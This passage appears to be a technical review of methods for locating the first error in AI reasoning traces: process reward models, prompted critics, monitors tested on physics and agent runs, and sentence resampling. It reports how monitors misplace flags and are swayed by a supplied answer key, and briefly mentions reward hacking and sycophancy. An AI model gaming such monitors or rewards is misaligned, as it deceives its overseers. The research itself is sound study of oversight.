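They also tested how to turn eight completions into a label. Each increase in the number of successes required for a step to count as correct made the PRM worse, so they recommend counting a step as wrong only if all eight completions fail. Hard labels did much better than soft ones once the data had been filtered. Soft labels give many correct steps a value below 1 just because the problem is difficult, which blurs the difference between correct and wrong steps.

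Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPRM*, try to correct for difficulty by dividing the success rate after a step by the success rate before it. They count the step as correct if the ratio is at least 0.8. If a step lowers the rate from 0.75 to 0.25, the ratio is 0.33 and the step counts as wrong, whereas the hard-label rule would accept it. They also sample more completions for harder problems, up to 128 per step. Using the ratio instead of hard labels raised their PRM's F1 from 73.2 to 75.2. A cut-off of 1.0 gave 72.3, worse than the hard labels, perhaps because random variation in the sampling often makes the rate dip after a sound step.

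### Turning scores into a location

A trained PRM outputs a score for each partial trace, usually the estimated probability that it contains no error. The standard rule flags the first step that scores below a threshold and passes the trace if there is none. Consider these invented scores for an eight-step trace with its first error at step 5:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
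| Score | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

A threshold of 0.5 flags the right step. A threshold of 0.7 flags step 3, which is too early, and 0.3 flags step 7, which is too late. A threshold of 0.05 flags no step, so the trace passes.

On correct traces, a higher threshold can only add false alarms. On traces with errors, it catches some errors that a lower threshold would miss or flag late, but it also moves some correct flags to an earlier, sound step. As the threshold increases, the share of errors located exactly therefore tends to rise and then fall.

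The best threshold depends on how the grader uses the flag. If graders read on from the flagged step, an early flag only adds reading time, but a late one can make them miss the error, so a high threshold is safer. A grader who reads only the flagged step sees the wrong text whether the flag is early or late. The threshold also has to suit the difficulty of the problems, particularly if the labels came from rollouts, because scores then tend to drop on hard problems even when every step is sound.

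The formula that Gadetsky and colleagues use in training offers a way to do without a threshold. If *r*(*t*) is the score at step *t*, the probability that the first error is at step *j* is

*P*(*j*) = *r*(1) × *r*(2) × … × *r*(*j*−1) × (1 − *r*(*j*))

For the trace above, this gives 35% for step 5 and 28% for step 3, with no other step above 11%. The detector can output the most probable position, and a grader with time to read a second step knows which one to choose. These percentages are only as reliable as the scores used to calculate them.

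### Scores, written checks and prompted critics

A PRM that only outputs scores takes the least compute to run. The model processes the trace once, without writing anything, and a small added network converts its internal state after each step into a number. For each step, GenPRM first writes an analysis in words and a short Python program, runs the program, and then answers yes or no to whether the step is correct. The probability of "yes" is the score. GenPRM can repeat this check several times and average the scores, which Zhao and colleagues call majority voting. A prompted critic writes one critique of the whole trace, and a user can run it several times and take the most common answer.

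The F1 scores below are for ProcessBench, as Zhao and colleagues list them. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the table is more useful for comparing methods than for choosing a critic today.

| Detector | What it writes for a ten-step trace | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Nothing | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Nothing | 78.3 |
| GenPRM-7B, one pass | 10 checks | 75.2 |
| GenPRM-7B, eight votes | 80 checks | 80.5 |
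| GenPRM-32B, eight votes | 80 checks | 82.6 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | A critique | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | A critique, after long reasoning | 83.7 |
| o1-mini, prompted | A critique, after long reasoning | 87.9 |

Writing out the check makes a large difference. When Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same 23,000 examples to answer yes or no without a check, its F1 was 60.0. Most of the gain comes from the analysis in words. With eight votes, GenPRM-7B scored 79.3 when it wrote only the analysis and 80.5 when it also wrote and ran the program, so someone who can't run code safely would lose very little by leaving out the program.

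Without extra training, QwQ-32B scored higher than every version of GenPRM, whose training examples it generated. GenPRM therefore seems to get most of a large critic's accuracy from a smaller model, but using eight votes per step cancels at least some of the saving in computation.

Training does seem to help when the models compared are the same size. GenPRM-32B is based on a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. When Wu and colleagues prompted that distilled model as a critic and took the majority of eight verdicts, it scored 73.6, nine points below GenPRM-32B. Training explains only part of that gap, because Wu and colleagues used a version of F1 that gives lower scores. Under their version, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 73.2 instead of 78.3.

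### Training with few or no step labels

All the trained detectors in the table needed labels from rollouts, a judge or both. Four papers from 2026 describe attempts to rely less on these labels, using different substitutes.

Gadetsky and colleagues rely on the knowledge of correct reasoning already present in an ordinary language model. They take a trace, put a plus sign after each step before a suspected error and a minus sign after the suspect step, and measure the probability the model assigns to those signs. The higher the probability, the more plausible the position. They do this for several traces in one prompt, so that the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones, and then train a PRM to choose positions with a high joint score. They had to correct the joint score because it can be very high when the error is marked at the same position in every trace, wherever the real errors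 are.

The trained PRM had an F1 of 58.3 on GSM8K and 39.8 on Omni-MATH, compared with 49.8 and 26.6 for the same language model scoring one trace at a time. Its average over the four parts of ProcessBench is about 48, close to what Zhang and colleagues got with labels from a much larger judge and well below what they got with human labels. The base models differ, so the comparison is rough. Gadetsky and colleagues accept that their PRM may be worse than the best supervised PRMs at locating errors. They point out that it is as good at picking solutions, and that when it was used as a reward in reinforcement learning, models found fewer ways to earn high scores without reasoning well.

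Another approach learns from final answers alone. A model that has only learned to score whole solutions already has some ability to locate errors. Qwen notes that its 72-billion-parameter model of this kind beat some open PRMs on ProcessBench, and Zhang and colleagues put its F1 at 38.9. Jia and colleagues improve on this by building the link between steps and outcome into the training. Their PRM gives each partial trace a probability *p*(*t*) of containing an error, then combines these into one prediction for the whole trace:

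prediction = Σ *w*(*t*) *p*(*t*), where *w*(*t*) is proportional to exp(*p*(*t*)/*α*)

Training pushes this prediction towards 1 if the final answer was wrong and towards 0 if it was right. The partial traces that look worst get the most weight, because one bad step can ruin the whole chain of reasoning. With probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 and *α* = 0.5, the last two get 82% of the weight and the prediction is 0.72, whereas a plain average would give 0.475.

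Taking the highest probability would match the principle more exactly, but when Jia and colleagues tried it, the PRM learned to judge only the complete trace and gave useless scores for partial traces. The weighted sum prevents this by giving every partial trace some weight. They report that their PRM locates errors better than earlier ones trained on outcomes. They also prove that under certain conditions the training recovers the true step labels, but the proof assumes that a trace is labeled "wrong" exactly when it contains an error. Labels based on final answers don't meet this assumption on hard problems, because the training would treat all the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that reach the right answer as sound.

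*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* combines a few step labels with many final answers. For every step, the PRM estimates a break probability, that the step introduces an error into sound reasoning, and a repair probability, that it fixes an earlier error. If *g*(*t*) is the probability that the reasoning is sound after step *t*, then

*g*(*t*) = *g*(*t*−1) × (1 − break) + (1 − *g*(*t*−1)) × repair

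In the first five steps of the pen trace, the break probability might be 0.9 at step 2 and 0.85 at step 5, and the repair probability 0.9 at step 3, with all the others at 0.05. The scores would then be 0.95, 0.10, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.14. The standard threshold rule still flags step 2, but the scores also show the repair at step 3 and the second, lasting error at step 5. Few other PRMs can represent a repair followed by another error.

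The step labels came from a random 20% of PRM800K, and three quarters of the examples in each training batch had only a final answer. Because PRM800K's labels stop at the first error, the PRM has to learn about repairs from final answers. It beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM by an average of 5.6% when guiding a search for solutions and by 2.1% as a reward in reinforcement learning, but it is weaker at locating first errors. Nobody has yet shown that its repair probabilities are accurate on long traces.

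In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) create traces with an error at a known step. They build a chain of logical deductions, verify every step with a symbolic prover, and then replace one conclusion with a false one. The prover confirms that the false conclusion doesn't follow from the earlier steps, and recomputes the later steps as if it were true. A language model then rewrites the chain in ordinary prose. The trace stays coherent after the error, much as a real one does when the solver fails to notice a mistake.

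These traces have been disappointing as training data for mathematics. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 of them raised its F1 on ProcessBench from 4.1 to 10.0, and training on 20,000 raised it to 19.2, still lower than any of the rollout-trained PRMs above. The traces may be more valuable as a test, because their labels are not in dispute. On 100 such traces of 7 to 10 steps, Gemini 3.1 identified the first bad step 82.5% of the time, GPT-5 57.5%, and Kimi K2.5 10.3%.

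Chi and Wang also had the models label every step, and Gemini 3.1 labelled 94.1% of steps correctly. They take the gap between this and its 82.5% accuracy at finding the first error as a sign that localisation is a harder skill than judging steps. But some gap is expected, because finding an error at step 5 requires judging five steps in a row correctly. If mistakes were independent, a model with 94.1% step accuracy would do that 74% of the time, so Gemini 3.1 did better at localisation than its step accuracy would suggest.

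Formal checking can still produce wrong labels if the trace must first be translated. *LeanPRM* translates ordinary proofs into Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and labels a step as wrong if Lean rejects it. In one of its examples, a step correctly uses the fact that *x* − *y* divides *x*ᵐ − *y*ᵐ. The translation gave the name of the library theorem in a form that Lean didn't accept, so *LeanPRM* labeled the step "incorrect".

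### Choosing a detector

For a few hundred or a few thousand traces, it makes sense to prompt the strongest available reasoning model several times on each trace. This takes no training, and if the votes split between two steps, the grader should read both. For millions of traces, or for use inside a training run, a PRM that only outputs scores is the practical choice. In mathematics, the released Qwen models are a sensible starting point. GenPRM suits cases in between, such as when the traces must stay on local hardware that can only run a small model.

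How to train a new detector depends first on whether the problems have checkable answers. If they do, rollouts and a model judge can label the traces, and keeping only the traces on which they agree reduces the amount of training data. If they don't, rollouts and outcome-based training are ruled out, which leaves human labels, a model judge or the method of Gadetsky and colleagues. Wherever the training labels come from, the threshold is best set on an expert-marked sample of the traces to be checked.

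A detector used to train a reasoning model may not need to produce good scores. Liu and colleagues use a PRM only to find the first error in a failed attempt, then reward the steps before it and penalise the rest. In a sample of 3,000 failed attempts, 88% began with at least one correct step, and on average the first 34% of the steps were correct. Flagging the error too early would withhold the reward from some correct steps, and flagging it too late would reward the error, so a cautious user would set the threshold high here too.

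## Why the flag often lands on the wrong step

Detectors are better at recognizing that a trace contains an error than at locating it. On ProcessBench, where detection has nearly saturated, a strong critic still flagged the wrong step in about 18% of the erroneous traces. The gap widens on harder problems, and a study of physics solutions shows which steps get flagged instead.

### Eight monitors on hard physics

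Yeadon and colleagues took their problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that current models still often get wrong. They kept physics questions that had an exact answer, involved no images and needed several steps of reasoning, and dropped those that were ill-posed or had more than one defensible answer. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered the remaining 79 questions once, producing 237 traces. Of the 99 questions the team reviewed closely, 16 had an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer.

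Labelling the traces took months. Physicists marked the first false step in 174 of them. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled all 237, GPT-5.5 argued against those labels and produced its own, and Claude gave a final verdict after reading the whole exchange. The physicists and the models agreed on whether a trace contained an error 79% of the time. When both named a step, they named the same one 51% of the time, compared with 15% for random choices. The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. The final set has 130 traces with a right answer and no error, 83 with a wrong answer, and 24 with a right answer and an error in the reasoning.

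People find it hard to agree on which step contains the error. In a pilot study, six annotators who had a training video and worked examples independently marked the same 18 traces. Pairs agreed on whether a trace contained an error 86% of the time, but named the same step only 43% of the time and came within one step of each other 64% of the time. Their discussions were most often about exploratory reasoning, where a model tries an approach and drops it. Some of the flags counted as misplaced would therefore have matched another trained person's label.

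Yeadon and colleagues then tested eight language models, which they call monitors, on detecting the errors. The monitors ranged from the small Qwen3-32B to the frontier model Claude Fable 5. Each read the question and the complete trace, flagged the trace if it found an error, and gave the number of the first false step. The main measure of detection was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of erroneous traces that a monitor flags and the share of clean traces that it passes. Guessing gives 0.5.

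Without the reference answer, the monitors had a mean balanced accuracy of 0.637. They named the exact step in 26.1% of the erroneous traces, flagged a step too early in 14.7%, and flagged one too late in 20.9%. In the other 38.3% they named no step, almost always because they had judged the trace correct. When a monitor did name a step in an erroneous trace, it was the right one about 42% of the time.

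These averages cover very different monitors. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 94.5% of all traces, so it caught nearly every error but passed only 8% of the clean ones. The strongest monitor flagged 73% of the erroneous traces. Yeadon and colleagues plot its localisation rate without giving the number, but it can't exceed 73%, because a monitor can't locate an error in a trace it passes.

Disputed labels explain some of the poor localisation. On the 19 traces where the physicists, the models and the final label all picked the same step, the monitors located 38.2% of the errors. People probably agree most easily on obvious errors, so even this figure may overstate how well the monitors locate errors.

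Yeadon and colleagues also had the monitors read one step at a time with the later steps hidden, as they would have to when watching a model at work. Exact localisation fell to 19.6%, and the monitors missed 42.2% of the errors. Part of the difficulty is that a monitor can raise a false alarm at every step. One that wrongly flagged 5% of sound steps would flag about 46% of sound twelve-step traces, if its mistakes were independent. In the experiment, DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged about 82% of the clean traces and Fable 5 only about 3%. Hiding the later steps also removes any evidence they would have given of an earlier mistake. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't separate the two effects.

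### What the correct answer adds

Data sets for testing detectors usually come with reference answers, so it is natural to supply them. Yeadon and colleagues ran the same test again with the correct answer in the prompt. They told the monitors that it was known to be correct and warned them that a right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. Mean balanced accuracy rose to 0.796, and the flags moved:

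| Where the monitors put the flag | No answer supplied | Correct answer supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first error | 14.7% | 11.0% |
| On the first error | 26.1% | 37.9% |
| After the first error | 20.9% | 34.7% |
| No step named | 38.3% | 16.5% |

Most of the improvement in localisation comes from flagging more traces. Among flags that name a step, the share naming the right step rose only from 42% to 45%, while the share naming a later step rose from 34% to 42%. A monitor that can detect a wrong answer may search backwards from it and stop at the first suspicious step, which is often a consequence of the real mistake. Yeadon and colleagues say the late flags are consistent with this explanation, but their experiment doesn't test it.

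The gain in detection requires even less reading. When given the correct answer, the monitors flagged 95% of the wrong-answer traces, up from about 65%, which they could do just by comparing two answers. A program that flagged every trace with a wrong answer and passed all the others would have a balanced accuracy of 0.888 on this set, well above the monitors' average, without locating any errors.

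To test how far the monitors relied on the comparison, the team gave seven of them 82 traces with wrong answers and presented each trace's own answer as the one known to be correct. The flagging rate was 66 percentage points lower than when the monitors had the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they had no answer. Without an answer, the monitors had located the error exactly in 177 cases. With the false answer, they dropped 98 of those diagnoses, or 55%.

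The reverse test used 50 clean traces, each paired with a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. Flagging rose by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the monitors placed the supposed error at a step inside the reasoning instead of at the conclusion, although the traces had been labeled error-free. A step number and a one-sentence explanation can therefore look like careful checking when the monitor has only detected that two answers differ. If the answer key is wrong, a grader who reads only the flagged step will see a sound step with a plausible objection to it.

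Asking the monitors for a verdict first and then revealing the answer worked somewhat better. Exact localisation reached 41.8%, the highest of any condition. But the monitors also withdrew some correct flags from traces whose final answer was right, and did so more often than when the team only invited them to reconsider.

### Right answers with errors inside

Comparing answers can't help monitors catch the error in the 24 traces that contain one but still reach the right answer. The monitors flagged about 52% of these traces without seeing the correct answer and 44% when they saw it. The sample is too small to establish that seeing the answer made them worse, but it shows no sign that it helped.

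Most of these errors did not affect the answer. In one derivation, the model put the same wrong factor into two expressions, and the factor cancelled when the model combined them. In another, the model made a false claim about the rank of a matrix and corrected it several steps later.

The argument for the answer failed in only two traces. One question asked, among other things, whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a particular resonance frequency. The model argued that an *amplitude* decreases and answered "down". That answer is right, but the reason is that the mute's added mass lowers the frequency. The other question asked how many values in a physical spectrum lie below 14. The model claimed that two of them were exactly equal, when they are about 11.79 and 11.85. Both are below 14, so its count was correct.

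A grader looking for unsound reasoning would most want to catch these two traces. The monitors flagged them in 88% of readings without the answer and 56% with it, but two traces can't support a general conclusion. The set may also contain more such cases, because the people and models who labeled it had the reference answers and may have read right-answer traces less critically.

### The source of an error and its exposure

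Even a careful detector would often flag errors late if mistakes tend to become visible only after several more steps. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an error's source, the step that introduces it, from its exposure, the first step at which a checker can see that something is wrong.

One example is a medical trace about a ten-year-old boy with newly diagnosed diabetes. Step 2 commits too early to an unsupported claim about the cause. Steps 3 and 4 discuss genetic susceptibility and immune cells, and both look reasonable. Step 5 mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells", which is plainly wrong because beta cells produce insulin and furosemide is a drug. A detector that checked each step against the earlier ones flagged step 5, but the label marks step 2.

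Progression-aware Reasoning Origin (PRO) is a method that prompts an ordinary language model and needs no training. It first checks each step in two ways. The incoming check tests whether the question and the earlier steps support the step, as most step-by-step detectors do. The outgoing check tests whether the step gives a valid basis for the next one. A step that fails the incoming check counts as exposed. If a step passes the incoming check but fails the outgoing one, the fault could lie in that step, in the next step or in how the text was divided. PRO then splits the two steps into smaller pieces and checks them again. If the conflict disappears, PRO moves on; if not, the first of the two steps also counts as exposed.

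The exposed step is only a starting point. The model reads the whole trace and proposes possible sources, and PRO keeps a shortlist of up to five that always includes the exposed step. It tries to repair each candidate by rewriting it, then repeats the two checks to see whether the conflict is gone. The model then chooses a source based on the order of the candidates, the exposed step and the results of the repairs. For a trace exposed at step 6, this takes at least 24 model calls: twelve checks, one proposal, five rewrites, five re-checks and a final choice.

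Wang and colleagues prove that adding the outgoing check can't delay the point of exposure, but they don't prove that an earlier alarm is right. Their result follows almost immediately from the definitions, since an extra alarm can only make the first alarm earlier or leave it where it was.

The outgoing check can also miss errors, because it covers only the next step. In the pen trace, the invented 400-euro rule leads logically to the step that refuses the discount, so the outgoing check would pass it. Only the incoming check, given the question, could catch it. When a false step and its consequences fit together well, PRO has to rely on the model's proposals from the whole trace.

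The fairest comparison is with Graph of Verification (GoV), a method that checks each step only against what comes before it. The figures below are averages over the four language models tested with both methods. F1 combines the first two columns, as on ProcessBench.

| Test set and method | Errors located exactly | Sound traces passed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics, GoV | 71.9% | 95.2% | 81.8 |
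| Grade-school mathematics, PRO | 74.0% | 93.3% | 82.4 |
| Medical reasoning, GoV | 25.7% | 77.4% | 37.1 |
| Medical reasoning, PRO | 36.9% | 69.8% | 47.0 |

On the 400 mathematics traces taken from ProcessBench, PRO was hardly better than GoV. With one of the four models, it located as many errors as GoV and raised slightly more false alarms. On medical reasoning, PRO located about eleven more of every hundred errors, but it also raised about eight more false alarms per hundred sound traces. The team made the erroneous medical traces by inserting mistakes into existing ones, so the gain may differ in size for mistakes that models make on their own.

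A test on sums over triangles of numbers is consistent with the idea that PRO helps more when errors can carry through more steps. At depth 2, GoV scored 99.4 and PRO 98.4. At depth 8, GoV scored 46.6 and PRO 56.5.

Most of PRO's benefit seems to come from choosing among candidates. When Wang and colleagues removed that stage, F1 on the mathematics traces fell from 79.1 to 57.8 with the model tested. Removing the outgoing check and the refinement as well brought it back up to 68.6, so those two were harmful without the selection stage. They raise extra alarms that the selection stage has to sort through. GoV scored about 79.3 with the same model on the same traces, so in this case the full method only made up for a weaker starting point.

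### First errors in the work of agents

The distance between an error's source and its exposure matters more for agents, whose runs are longer and whose mistakes may have lasting effects, such as a deleted file. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 runs by five models on 200 tasks and had people label all 8,509 of the agents' steps as correct and useful, neutral, or wrong. Two annotators labelled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of the steps. They could consult labels from three language models, which could have biased them, but a separate group that labelled 100 runs without this help matched 84% of the original labels.

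The best of the 20 detectors was Gemini 3 Flash Preview with its reasoning mode on. It labelled 81.6% of the steps correctly but got the first error right in only 65.8% of the runs. (A run without errors counts as right if the detector finds none.) The two scores move in opposite directions across the four groups of tasks:

| Task set | Average steps per run, roughly | Steps labelled correctly | First error right |
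|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, questions that need several look-ups | 4 | 75.8% | 70.4% |
| GAIA, research on the web | 7 | 79.7% | 65.2% |
| BFCL, tasks with many tool calls | 10 | 81.8% | 64.0% |
| τ²-Bench, long customer-service conversations | 14 | 83.4% | 63.6% |

The labelling rule helps explain this, because steps that build on an uncorrected mistake also count as wrong, as they do under Yang and colleagues' propagation rule. Suppose an agent goes wrong at step 4 of 12 and never recovers. A detector that marks only steps 7 to 12 as wrong labels 9 of the 12 steps correctly, but its flag is three steps late. Longer runs leave more room for a detector to label most steps correctly and still flag the mistake late.

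Chains of errors may make the root cause harder to find than its consequences, as Fan and colleagues suggest, but locating the first error also takes several correct judgements in a row, as in Chi and Wang's test. The groups also differ in more than length, so it is better to compare runs within each group. Every detector did worse on the longest quarter of runs in each group, with accuracy dropping by 4 to 13 points on steps and by 11 to 22 points on first errors.

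Detectors also make mistakes that would put the flag too late or too early. Fan and colleagues looked most closely at two detectors, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and an open model from the Qwen3 family, and found that both labeled steps as correct too readily. A detector that does this misses a subtle original error and flags a more obvious later one, or flags nothing. They also found detectors that marked sound steps as wrong for not meeting requirements the task didn't contain. If that happens before the real error, the flag comes too early.

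### How far around a flag to read

An obvious remedy is to read a little on both sides of the flag, which would have reached the error after about half of the misplaced flags on ProcessBench. The physics traces give a less encouraging result. From the published figures, it is possible to work out how often various rules for reading would have put the first error in front of the grader:

| What the grader reads | Errors covered, no answer supplied | Errors covered, correct answer supplied |
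|---|---|---|
| The flagged step | 26% | 38% |
| One step on each side as well | 37% | 52% |
| The flagged step and everything after it | 41% | 49% |
| The flagged step and everything before it | 47% | 73% |
| The whole of every flagged trace | 62% | 84% |

The window of three steps covers about a quarter of a typical erroneous trace in this set, so it would catch some misplaced flags by chance. Yeadon and colleagues estimated this effect by working out what would happen if each monitor flagged the same traces but chose the step at random. On those figures, about 31% of the monitors' misplaced flags were next to the error, and so within the window, compared with about 25% of misplaced random ones. Once a monitor has missed the right step, its flag is little help in choosing which of the neighbouring steps to read.

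A narrow window helps with disputed labels, since two adjacent steps are often equally plausible as the first error. It would not settle every dispute, because the pilot annotators' labels were more than one step apart in over a third of comparisons. It also would have missed the source of the error in the diabetes example, which was three steps before the flag. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traced failures in agent runs to their origins and found that the distance can be far longer.

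Reading back from the flag to the question is a better rule than reading on, because the flag lands after the error more often than before it. Late flags outnumbered early ones by about three to one when the detector had the correct answer, and by closer to three to two when it had no answer.

The grader can begin with the question and the flagged step. If the step is wrong, the grader should read everything before it, looking for an earlier mistake that it depends on. If the step is sound, the flag may be early, late or a false alarm, and the grader needs to read the whole trace. In agent runs, the opening steps are worth checking either way, because many of the first errors in HotpotQA and GAIA occurred at step 1, often through a badly formed tool call. This procedure saves much less time than reading one step would, because the grader can skip text only when the flagged step is wrong,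 and then only the text after it.

The table assumes that graders recognise the error when they reach it, so the real figures would be lower. Reading around flags also doesn't help with unflagged traces. Without the reference answer, the monitors named no step in 38% of the erroneous physics traces, and a grader who opened only flagged traces would have missed most of those errors.

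## Resampling a trace to measure what each sentence changes

The detectors described so far all judge the text of a trace. Anyone who can run the model that wrote the trace can instead remove a sentence, let the model continue without it, and see whether the answers change. This test doesn't require judging whether the sentence is correct.

### Forcing an early answer

In an older experiment, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut traces short and made the model answer immediately. Bogdan and colleagues tried this before proposing their own method. After each sentence, they added a phrase that introduces the final answer and had the model complete it 100 times. They measured a sentence's importance by the difference between the answers the model gave just before and after it.

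By this measure, calculations are the most important sentences. This is expected because a model that has to answer immediately can use little beyond the results it has already written. But the measure undervalues the earlier steps that led to them. Suppose a model decides in sentence 10 to solve a problem by substitution and gets the result in sentence 40. If it has to answer after any sentence from 10 to 39, it can only guess. The measure therefore assigns all the importance to sentence 40, even though the model was almost certain to write it once it had chosen substitution.

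### Letting the model finish

Resampling avoids this by letting the model complete its reasoning each time. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) had used a similar method in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* to look for single tokens at which a text could branch towards different answers. Bogdan and colleagues applied the idea to reasoning models and to whole sentences. Their traces averaged about 29 tokens per sentence, so resampling at every token would have taken about 29 times as much computation.

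For each sentence, the procedure is:

1. Cut the trace just before the sentence and draw 100 rollouts. Each one begins with a replacement for the sentence.
2. Cut the trace just after the sentence and draw another 100. These all contain the original.
3. From the first set, discard the rollouts whose replacement means much the same as the original.
4. Compare the final answers in what remains of the first set with those in the second.

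The second set for one sentence is also the first set for the next, so the whole trace takes about 100 rollouts per sentence. For the third step, an embedding model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity between two lists measures how close the sentences are in meaning. Bogdan and colleagues kept a replacement if its similarity to the original was below 0.8, the median for all such pairs in their data.

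They measure the difference between the two sets of answers with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If *p*(*a*) is the share of rollouts that end at answer *a* without the sentence, and *q*(*a*) is the share with it, then

importance = Σ *p*(*a*) ln( *p*(*a*) / *q*(*a*) )

where the sum runs over all the answers. The result is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and it is zero if the two distributions are identical. Suppose the model is right in 80% of rollouts with the sentence and 30% without it, and count all wrong answers as one. The importance is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58. If the share of right answers falls only from 80% to 78%, the importance is about 0.001.

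The third step can change the score a lot. Suppose 60 of the 100 replacements in the first example are paraphrases of the original sentence, and the model answers correctly 80% of the time after a paraphrase and 30% of the time after one of the other 40. Without the filter, the model would be right 60% of the time overall, and the importance would be about 0.10 instead of 0.58.

A high score doesn't show whether a sentence helped or did harm, or even whether it affected accuracy. If the model is right in 20% of rollouts with or without the sentence, but the sentence changes the shares of two wrong answers from 10% and 70% to 70% and 10%, its importance is 1.17, twice that of the sentence that raised accuracy by 50 points. Someone debugging a model should therefore also look at the accuracy before and after the sentence, which Bogdan and colleagues plot for their examples. The formula also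 gives infinity if an answer turns up without the sentence but never with it, so anyone computing it from samples has to adjust for empty counts, for instance by adding a small amount to each count.

### How much of a score is noise

If the true accuracy is 80%, an estimate from 100 rollouts has a standard error of 4 points, so a measured fall from 80% to 78% can't be distinguished from sampling noise. A two-point gap would need about 3,300 rollouts on each side to be twice its standard error. A fall from 80% to 30% is about eight standard errors with only 100 rollouts on each side.

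Chance also inflates the scores, because the divergence can't be negative. For a sentence that makes no difference at all, the expected score is roughly

(*k* − 1)/2 × (1/*n* + 1/*m*)

where *k* is the number of different answers and *n* and *m* are the numbers of rollouts in the two sets. With two answers and 100 rollouts in each set, that comes to 0.01 nats, about eight times the score for a real fall from 80% to 78%. With five answers it is 0.04. If only 8 replacements survive the filter, the figure for two answers rises to about 0.07. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their scores become erratic when fewer than about ten replacements differ in meaning from the original.

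That happens more with some kinds of sentence than with others. When the model rewrites a calculation, it usually produces much the same calculation, but it often replaces a plan or an expression of doubt with something different. The filter may also be too coarse for arithmetic. An embedding model is likely to represent "12 × 15 = 170" and "12 × 15 = 180" almost identically, so the filter would discard exactly the replacements that fix step 2 of the pen trace. This may partly explain why calculations score low. Comparing the numbers directly would work better for studying numerical errors.

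### Which sentences scored highest

Bogdan and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B ten times on each of 1,000 problems from the MATH dataset. They chose ten hard problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. GPT-4o then sorted the sentences in these traces into eight categories by what each sentence does.

About a third of the sentences were calculations, the largest category, but they scored low. Sentences that make a plan, express doubt or turn back scored highest, which is close to the reverse of what forced answering gave. Checks of earlier work scored fairly low, and announcements of the final answer scored lowest, since the model has usually settled on an answer by then. An 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama gave the same pattern on the same ten problems.

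The chosen problems suit the method, because if a model solves a problem 99% of the time, most sentences can do little to change the answer and the scores will be near zero throughout. But ten mathematics problems are a small sample for drawing conclusions about kinds of sentence. *Understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes* adapts the procedure to legal reasoning, measuring each sentence by whether resampling it switches the verdict between guilty and innocent. *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń, 2026) uses a similar counterfactual analysis to find the sentences that commit a model to agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion.

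In one of the ten problems, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It starts from the fact that each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, multiplies five by four and gets 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. In sentence 12 the model raises the possibility that a leading zero might matter. In sentence 13 it proposes converting the number to decimal and calculating the length from that. The result is 419,430, which needs 19 binary digits. The model then points out the conflict with its earlier answer, repeats the calculation and, in sentence 66, identifies the leading zero as the explanation.

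Sentence 13 has the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. The share of rollouts that reach 19 declines from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumps at sentence 13. Among five of the model's replacements for sentence 13, the two that led to the right answer proposed converting the number to decimal or converting it step by step. The three that failed proposed looking at the binary form of the first digit or digits, or thinking about the conversion in general. Forced answering does not show the jump because the model has calculated nothing new by the end of sentence 13.

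A person reading the trace might well choose sentence 12, which names what the model has overlooked, or sentence 66, which explains it, but neither is where the answers changed most. Bogdan and Macar say that reading a trace by eye will often miss the most influential sentences. A first-error detector should flag yet another sentence, the claim that the number has 20 binary digits, which comes a few sentences before the model abandons that claim.

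The same rollouts can show how a sentence affects later sentences as well as the final answer. Bogdan and colleagues compare how often a later sentence, or one very like it, appears with and without the earlier one. A difference of 0.39 means that the later sentence is 39 percentage points more likely when the earlier one is there. In one example, the model has to find how many more 4s than 8s there are in the page numbers of a 488-page book. It counts 48 fours in the units place when there are 49, so it answers 89 instead of 90. It then remarks that the difference seems large, which makes a step-by-step review 32 points more likely. Late in the trace it decides to recheck the hundreds place, which makes the closing statement of the answer 41 points more likely, but the hundreds count was already right. A grader who followed the strongest links would see why the model kept checking but could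 still miss the error in the units place.

### The cost, and cheaper substitutes

A trace of 144 sentences needs 14,400 rollouts. If rollouts average half the length of the original trace, or about 2,100 tokens, the total is roughly 30 million tokens, about 7,000 times the length of the trace. The twenty traces together would take about 600 million. The whole trace is only about 4,200 tokens, so resampling is not a practical way for a grader to avoid reading it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) say resampling is limited mainly by the compute it requires, and they consider it better suited to offline analysis than to real-time monitoring. Bogdan and Macar suggest using it as the ground truth for developing methods that need less compute.

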